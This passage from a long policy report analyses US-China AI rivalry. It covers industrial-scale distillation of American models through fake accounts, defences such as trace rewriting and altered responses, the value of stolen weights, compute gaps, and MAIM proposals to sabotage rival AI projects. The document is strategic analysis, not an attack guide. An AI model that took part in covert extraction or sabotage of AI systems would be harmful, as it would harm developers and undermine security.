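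The agencies inferred from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work. This reasoning is weak, because a large and well-organised campaign shows that a company badly wanted the answers, but not how much the answers improved its models. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They may well be right, but as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, they offered no cost accounting of their own.

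The agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness would be unsurprising, because Anthropic had made its accusations public in February and US officials had complained to Chinese regulators in July. Whether Beijing ordered the campaigns matters much more, and the best public evidence suggests that it did not have to. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

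### China's reply

At the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique of AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, according to a US official quoted by Reuters. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that after the September advisory Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, rejected the charges and called them a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. It also reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the American campaign as a new round of technology controls in the name of distillation and attributed it to unease about China's open models.

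The officials are right about distillation itself, which the three American agencies also called legitimate and useful. But the reply does not address the fake accounts. A company does not need to hide its identity to distil its own model, or an open one whose licence allows it.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In a joint report of 20 November with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

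Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the best American ones by a few months. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent invention does. That may be right, but a follower that learned from published papers and newly hired staff would also trail at a fairly steady distance. So would one whose compute grew at the same rate as the leader's, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation. Chinese models also lagged by months in 2023, before the campaigns that the agencies describe.

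In October 2026, the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which compares the accusations with a measure of AI progress. It uses Anthropic's counts and approximate values from Epoch AI's capability index, read off a chart. By its reading, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The paper gives later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of 5.

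These figures fit the strong version of the American claim poorly. The gap was smallest only a few months after the earliest campaign for which the agencies give a date, and it tripled during a year when more companies joined in. Distillation may still have kept the gap from growing further. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. Its counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified them.

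One of these companies could run a better test by training the same model twice, with and without the American answers, but it has little reason to publish the results. Outsiders can at best hope to detect whether distillation took place. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some small models on a teacher's reasoning and others without it, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. Their test caught every distilled model while allowing a 2% false alarm rate. However, the suspect models had only about three billion parameters, and the test does not measure how much a model gained from distillation.

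Recent attempts to block distillation provide some indirect evidence that American models' answers are of some use to Chinese developers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter defences at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new US limits on Chinese firms' use of overseas data centres, are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But both restrictions arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from losing the answers. The one published estimate covers only the loss of compute. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

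Distillation has probably helped Chinese companies a good deal, particularly in coding and reasoning. The claim that it is the main reason these companies have kept up goes beyond anything the US government or the laboratories have published.

### Contracts, secrets and lawful learning

The word "theft" is used for acts that the law treats differently. Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to Reuters. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. A customer who violates these terms has broken a contract, and the company can close the account and sue for damages. Suing is difficult when the copier is in China and bought access from a reseller, because the reseller, not the copier, agreed to the terms.

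Trade-secret theft is more serious and can be a crime. Under US federal law, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret, and someone must have acquired it by improper means. Misrepresentation counts as improper, but reverse engineering does not. An answer that a company sends to any paying customer is hard to call a secret. A laboratory would have a stronger case over reasoning that it hides from customers, especially if the copier used false identities to get it. That may be why the US officials in Chengdu said only that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property.

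Other ways of learning from a model's outputs are lawful, or at least very hard to stop. Companies can train on the answers of open models whose licences permit it. They can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to block than direct attacks. The House committees found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

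Some in Washington want tougher rules on distillation. Congress had not yet passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The government had not placed any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. American firms need a licence to export to companies on that list.

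For now, the laboratories mostly have to defend themselves. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that rewriting a model's visible reasoning could make it much less useful for training a copy while keeping the answers correct. The three agencies recommend a cruder defence, giving suspected copiers subtly altered responses without telling them. The Next Web objects that any ordinary customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way to know.

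### Models that outsiders cannot query

Epoch AI points out that the leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, which would make it hard for others to keep up through distillation.

In Harris's version of the scenario, the rival has no answers to train on until the launch, but copiers can then start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A copier must still gather enough answers and train on them, and Epoch AI gives three months as an example of the length of a training run. That would be too late if the first superintelligence decided the outcome within weeks.

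A spy can still steal the weights of a model that the public has never used, and a rival that can no longer distil a lab's models has more reason to steal them.

Secrecy also protects a model's answers only from outsiders. A laboratory that uses a secret model for its own research will accumulate huge numbers of transcripts, and a spy could steal those instead of the weights. The 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil R1 would fill about 16 gigabytes as plain text. At ten megabits per second, transferring them would take under four hours, compared with more than nine days for a one-terabyte set of weights.

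## What a stolen or copied model is worth

A rival that steals a model, or trains a copy on its answers, catches up with the leader for a while. How closely it catches up depends on its other resources, and how long the gain lasts depends mainly on how fast the leader improves its own models.

### Weights, methods, people and compute

A lab's lead depends on its weights, its training methods, the knowledge of its staff and its compute. A thief could get any of these without the others.

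A thief with the weights and enough chips can use the model as it stood on the day of the theft. The thief can also remove the safeguards, retrain the model for their own purposes, and distil from it without risking a ban, using output probabilities that paying customers never see. But the weights contain no record of how the laboratory produced them, so they are of limited help in building the next model.

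Training methods stay valuable for longer than weights, but they are useless until somebody uses compute to train a model with them. Staff knowledge is mostly unwritten and includes which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. An engineer who changes employers can fill the gaps in a set of stolen documents, but can do little without chips.

Compute is the only one of the four that nobody can copy. A state with plenty of compute can train good models from published methods without stealing secrets, and can test enough ideas to rediscover some of what the leader knows.

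Running a single copy of a stolen model takes little compute. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the eight-terabyte model in Dean's forecast would fit on 100 of them, which even Russia could obtain. One copy might be enough to search an enemy's software for flaws, but not to do the work of millions of people. Running more copies takes proportionally more chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best model, so a thief with a tenth of the compute could run about 30,000.

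### The compute gap

The most detailed recent comparison is between Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the Huawei site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a directory entry updated on 27 November, gives the American site 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would lower the figure to 5.5%.

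Neither percentage compares the two countries. Huawei's main AI chip is the Ascend 910C, and Horinger holds only about 11% of those the company had sold. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest sites, including some still under construction, are equivalent to only about 27% of the AI compute already deployed worldwide.

The national gap is smaller but still large. According to Epoch AI figures reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the United States has 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. The American advantage is therefore about seven to one. *AI 2027*'s guess that China would have 12% by mid-2026 was close.

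China is short of good chips, not of electricity or buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, little more than twice as much. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate, that Huawei will make 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. On either estimate, China's share of new production is well below its share of the existing stock, so the gap will probably widen unless China can buy or rent foreign chips.

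Memory is one bottleneck, but smuggling more of it would not let Huawei match Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips do less with each gigabyte.

However, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, July 2026) reported that Z.ai had finished a site that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, a full gigawatt would give about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a third of Colossus 2's total. But Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, neither of them Z.ai's, so much of the gigawatt may not be running yet.

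A gap of this size would not stop China from training one very large model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations per second. A single training run using the whole site at 40% of that speed could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. In 2023 the US government required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

A thief short of compute could probably train one successor to a stolen model, but it would struggle to find as many improvements to put into it as the leader finds. Besides the final training run, a laboratory has to use its chips to test many ideas on smaller models, generate practice problems for reinforcement learning, repeat failed runs and serve its users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a related point, that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more than individual training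 runs.

### What export controls still stop

In January 2026 the US loosened the chip export controls it had imposed in 2022, allowing case-by-case exports to China of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* reports that about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy H200s by mid-2026, but none had received any, because Chinese officials were discouraging the purchases to help domestic chipmakers. If the Chinese government thought a lead of a few months would decide everything, it probably would not discourage these purchases.

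Beijing could change its mind. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same raw speed, so three million of them would match the raw speed of about 37 Horingers, or two of Colossus 2.

Chinese companies can also use chips they do not own. The Carnegie Endowment (May 2026) noted that they could legally rent compute from data centres in the United States or third countries, and that this was more than enough to train frontier models. ByteDance, for example, got access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips by renting capacity from a company based in Malaysia, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026). Recent US limits on Chinese firms' use of overseas data centres narrow this route.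 A government would also hesitate to load stolen weights onto a foreign company's machines, because the company could find the weights or cut off the power.

Smuggling adds a smaller amount. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* suggests that smuggled chips could account for the difference. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, $3 billion would buy about 75,000 chips, nearly enough for another Horinger.

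In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group described Washington as still choosing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, but thought a middle path more likely than either.

### How quickly a stolen copy goes stale

A stolen model stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, while the leader keeps building better ones. One way to measure the growing gap is *algorithmic efficiency*, the training compute a laboratory needs to reach a given level of capability.

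Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then modelled capability as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The constant *k* is the gain in capability from extra compute. They estimated it at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used the same methods at different sizes. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

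If a thief cannot improve its copy, the leader's efficiency advantage after *t* years is 6 to the power *t*. After six months that is √6, or about 2.4, so the leader could train a model as good as the stolen one with about 41% of the original compute.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from 1 to 50 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier range of 2 to 6. The table shows how much the rate matters.

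| Time since the theft | Efficiency doubles each year | Sixfold each year | Fiftyfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 12 months | 2 | 6 | 50 |
| 24 months | 4 | 36 | 2,500 |

These figures cover the cost of training a model, not running it, and they leave out the leader's growing supply of chips. Ho and colleagues found that, with both sources of progress included, the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A six-month-old copy would trail by half that distance. Under their formula for converting capability into task length, the leader's new model could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as the copy could.

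The thief's own progress also limits how long the copy is worth having. Suppose a rival is seven months behind, advances as fast as the leader and learns nothing from the stolen model about how to build better ones. Its own models will catch up with the copy in seven months. If it needs two months to get the copy running on different chips, it has five months of use. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that a lag of nine months is possible, which would give the rival seven months of use. Theft therefore helps for longest the rivals that are furthest behind, though they are also the least likely to have the chips to use the copy.

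Stolen methods don't go out of date in this way. A rival that takes the methods as well as the weights can start its own research from the point the leader has reached, and will then fall behind only if it has less compute or weaker researchers.

### When the copy can do research

So far this section has treated the stolen model as a product that people use. If the model can also do AI research, the leader progresses faster and the copy becomes outdated sooner, but the thief can also use the copy for its own research.

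Suppose the leader's model triples the pace of algorithmic progress, as Agent-2 does for OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. The leader then makes 18 months of ordinary progress in six months. If efficiency ordinarily improves sixfold a year, the leader's improves by a factor of 6^1.5, or about 14.7, in that time. The table gives the leader's advantage over rivals in different positions after those six months. The multipliers are invented, but comparing the rows shows what the theft is worth.

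| Position of the rival | Leader's advantage after six months |
|---|---|
| Steals nothing, starts seven months behind and progresses at the ordinary pace | 17 |
| Steals the model and makes no further progress | 14.7 |
| Steals the model and its methods, and progresses at the ordinary pace | 6 |
| Steals both, and uses the copy to progress at half the leader's pace | 3.8 |
| Steals both, and uses the copy to progress as fast as the leader | 1 |

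In *AI 2027*, DeepCent progresses at half the leader's pace. After six months, a thief in that position is further behind than a thief in the ordinary case that did not improve its copy, which was behind by a factor of 2.4. But the theft has helped it more, because it would otherwise be behind by a factor of 17.

The pace would probably not stay constant, since each side could use its improved models to do more research. If both sides doubled their pace after three months, the fourth row would rise from 3.8 to 7.5. A small disadvantage in compute could then grow into a large disadvantage in algorithms. But good ideas could also soon become harder to find, in which case the leader would slow down first and the thief would narrow the gap.

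A rival would have trouble telling which of these was happening. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. The method also needs benchmark scores, so outsiders could not use it on an unreleased model.

### What spies did for the Soviet bomb

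The best historical comparison is Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The case is about as favourable to the thief as possible, because spies inside the main laboratory took the most important secrets and the Soviet Union had an enormous state programme ready to use them.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test. He had already passed on information about separating uranium. The plutonium bomb relied on *implosion*, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Implosion had been very hard to get right. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at the laboratory, separately told the Soviets about it, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied sketches of the moulds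 for the explosives.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. The bomb was nearly a copy of the one Fuchs had described. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, which implies that espionage saved it roughly two years.

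Even that may be generous, because the design was ready before the plutonium. The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945. A team it sent to occupied Germany found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work, estimated that this alone saved about a year. Soviet engineers still had to open mines, purify the metal and build a reactor to turn uranium into plutonium. The reactor started in June 1948, and the test took place soon after the reactor had produced enough plutonium for a bomb.

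American spending shows the same imbalance. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium, while about 4% went to Los Alamos, where Fuchs found the most valuable secrets.

Compute is like plutonium in that a country needs a large industry to produce it and cannot get it by copying a document, but the two differ in several ways.

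The Soviets still had to build a bomb from the description Fuchs gave them, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. China also already has some of the industry needed to use them, including about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Its position is closer to the one the Soviet Union would have been in if it had had a working reactor in 1945.

Time matters more in AI than it did with the atomic bomb. A 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, so it was worth having even though the Americans had better ones by then. At the sixfold annual rate, a four-year-old AI model has fallen behind by a factor of 6⁴, or about 1,300. That probably makes it worthless for economic competition, but a model that could design a dangerous weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2030.

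A stolen model that can do research might also help the thief improve its chips and factories as well as its algorithms, whereas plutonium can't help design a better reactor. New factories would still take years to build.

### A short-lived lead or a decisive theft

Rendall and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that espionage could make any advantage from advanced AI "ephemeral", a view they attribute to Helen Toner and to an earlier paper by two of the group, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. The other is that an intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage very quickly.

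The first view is too strong if it refers to a single theft. One copy of the weights would remove the leader's advantage in models for some months, but the United States would still have seven times China's compute and would keep improving its models. To stop the leader from regaining a lasting lead, the rival needs a steady supply of new secrets, for example from a spy who stays in place or staff who keep changing employers. The earlier worked example's assumption that a copy is worth half the prize is therefore hard to justify for a rival that steals once and has few chips, but easier to justify for one that can keep stealing.

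It is also hard to argue that stealing one generation of model could decide the contest while the leader keeps improving its own. In the table, no thief ends up ahead, and only one with enough compute to match the leader's pace draws level. A theft could put the rival ahead if the leader then stopped, perhaps because its own researchers had found the model dangerous, and the thief kept going. It could also be decisive if the stolen model were already so capable that further improvement mattered little, for example if it could disable a country's electricity grid even though better models existed.

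The most important threshold would be the ability to disarm a nuclear power. In Perry World House's collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not provide this ability. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, while the attacker cannot rehearse the strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, China and the United States could not defeat each other, even if the United States got AGI first or China stole one generation of models. The theft would then be worth a great deal of money and some military advantage.

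A thief would also have to turn the model into wealth or power, which CNAS thinks could sometimes be unworkable. The thief would have to do this with fewer chips and without the people who built the system. CNAS's doubt seems right for AI that works like other industrial technology, but less so for a system that could do most of this work itself.

The worst time for a laboratory to lose its weights would be just after its model became able to continue AI research without people, and before its next model had pulled far ahead. A thief that expected only one chance would want to wait until then. But CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, so the thief might steal a model a generation too early or wait so long that the laboratory had improved its defences.

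## Sabotage, military attack and the seizure of data centres

A rival that cannot steal a useful model, or lacks the chips to run enough copies of it, could still try to stop the leader. It could corrupt a training run, cut off a data centre's power or bomb the building. These would be *preventive attacks*, meaning force used now to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later. They bring losses and danger for the attacker too, so it is not obvious why a government would attack instead of bargaining.

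### The commitment problem

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, gave the standard explanation of why states fight when they could settle. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer. But when power is about to shift, nobody will be able to hold the rising state to a promise not to exploit its new strength, even if the promise is sincere. The declining state knows this and may fight while it still can. Fearon called this a *commitment problem*.

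Suppose that everything two states care about adds up to 1, and each now holds 0.5. If the leader gets superintelligence, it can take most of the follower's share, leaving the follower with 0.1. The follower would lose 0.2 by attacking now. If the attack is certain to stop the leader from getting superintelligence, the follower ends up with 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the follower waits, and the leader has probability *p* of getting superintelligence, the follower can expect 0.5 − 0.4*p*. Attacking is therefore better only if *p* is more than 50%.

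When the shift is certain, a successful attack leaves the follower with 0.3 and the leader with 0.5 at most. Both would do better under a deal that gave the follower 0.4 and the leader 0.6. But once the leader has superintelligence it can take 0.9, so the follower has no reason to trust an offer of 0.4.

An attack that might fail is much less attractive. In general it pays only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

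where *q* is the chance that the attack prevents the shift, *L* is what the follower would lose and *c* is the cost of attacking. With *q* at one half, *L* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.2, the left side reaches 0.2 only when the shift is certain, so the attack never pays. It also never pays, however well it works, if *c* is greater than *L*. Against a nuclear power it might easily be.

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, considers a technical way to make the leader's promise credible. The United States could design the rules governing its AI so that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to constrain itself like this. China would also need a way to confirm that the model in the data centre had the rule.

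### When leaders would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could tempt states into war. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables they use:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the different preventive strategies would be
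- how much those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

The first corresponds roughly to *p* and *L*, the second to *q*, and the third to *c*. The fourth also affects *L*, because a state expects to lose more if it thinks its rival will exploit any advantage.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

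The example helps explain the second finding. A follower that attacks before the launch has to guess whether the system will work and has only ordinary weapons to stop it, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and can use it to plan the attack. Suppose that such a state's position is worth 0.9 and would fall to 0.5 if its rival caught up, which is the same loss of 0.4. If its AI made an attack 90% likely to succeed and reduced the expected harm to itself from attacking to 0.1, an attack would be worthwhile once the rival had a 28% chance of catching up. The numbers are invented, but they show why the months after a launch could be more dangerous than the months before it, which the scenario usually focuses on. The weak point is the assumption that AGI would reduce the harm to the attacker, because it would not make nuclear retaliation any less harmful unless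 it could also prevent it.

According to Burdette and Demelash, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Import AI points out that anyone who shares these expectations and explains them well to policymakers makes a preventive attack more likely.

The decision to attack, like the decision to race, depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes this point in Perry World House's collection. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, *L* is much smaller than 0.4 for a nuclear power, but that keeps the peace only if its government agrees with him.

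### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival because the rival could either lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They argue that states will therefore sabotage such a project before it finishes, and that a state that expects sabotage may decide not to start. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

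The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages, getting into their phones and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
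| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Covert sabotage suits AI unusually well because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a disappointing model might be the result of sabotage or of bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues think that strikes on buildings are probably unnecessary. Delaney's list for IAPS includes more extreme options, such as assassinating leading researchers, hiring American criminals to blow up data centres, and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy its electronics. He expects China to be much less likely to use the more severe tactics.

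*Superintelligence Strategy* is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and the forecast varies in strength. The abstract states that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". The executive summary says the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three men wrote that they expect MAIM to become the default. The last version is the easiest to defend, because although states certainly spy on each other's AI companies, that falls well short of a settled expectation that any rush to build superintelligence will be sabotaged.

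The paper's historical cases are weaker than they look. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. Israel did bomb Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's in 2025, but both targets lacked nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out several conditions for the recommendation to work. Each side should know the escalation ladder and that the other is ready to climb it, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. States should improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles. They should put large AI data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from a chatbot service. They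 should also keep large stocks of chips away from rogue regimes.

One surprising condition is that states should leave their data centres vulnerable. It is modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a state with good defences might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data centre would also make construction take three to five times as long as usual and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

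### Objections and replies

Within days, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They see no obvious threshold at which to attack, and think intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Two governments watching each other this closely could end up in what the researchers call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

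Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can easily misjudge a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but satellite images don't reveal a breakthrough in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in two American administrations. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to build superintelligence and attack. Arnold adds that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it, so even a state that only wanted reassurance would appear to be stealing the technology.

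Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that China would worry about an American intelligence explosion even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But this doesn't fully answer the RAND critique. A government that has announced a policy of sabotage, prepared the attacks and left its own data centres exposed makes a false alarm more likely to lead to a real attack. The reply is a better defence of the parts of MAIM that improve visibility, such as inspections, than of the threats themselves.

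Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research, which they call an *intelligence recursion*, as one possible threshold, but they say a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid.

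MIRI, a research institute that favours halting work on superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* that waiting for autonomous research leaves very little margin for error. It adds that companies could approach autonomous research so gradually that no single step ever seemed to justify an attack. MIRI also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to get inspectors in, but a state cannot target its threat well until inspectors have told it what is going on. The state might therefore have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which other states would resist as blackmail.

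The key question is how much time rivals would have to act. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, warns that a recursion might be over before rivals could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean that it would last days or weeks, and say that most projections are for months to years. If a recursion is as fast as Abecassis fears, a rival that wants to stop it would have to attack before it starts, on much weaker evidence.

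Critics also question how much damage sabotage would do. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A laboratory that discovers a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version. It may also use several kinds of hardware, spread across sites run by different companies. The world's 60 or so largest AI sites are equivalent to only about 27% of deployed AI compute, so destroying all of them would leave most of the world's AI chips intact. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development still depends on enormous, conspicuous buildings, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

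Sabotage would therefore mostly cause delay. An attack that set the Americans back six months would nearly erase China's lag of about seven months, though the Americans could do the same to China. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the two countries commonly sabotage each other and both keep advancing at a slower pace. MIRI counts this against MAIM because neither country stops. But Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, and two programmes that keep slowing each other down come fairly close to that.

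The threat might not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, it might as well race and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined racer towards less alarming methods and make it divert money from research to protection. That is a more modest benefit than the paper's name for the regime suggests. To deter a government that thinks the prize is world domination, the threat would probably have to include the most extreme step on the escalation ladder, attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

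MAIM also conflicts with protecting weights from theft. IAPS lists not pursuing SL5, the highest security level, among the policies that would suit someone who wants MAIM, because a laboratory that keeps out China's best spies leaves Beijing with missiles as its main option. A laboratory could in principle stop at SL4, but a spy who can get in to check on a project can also steal the model.

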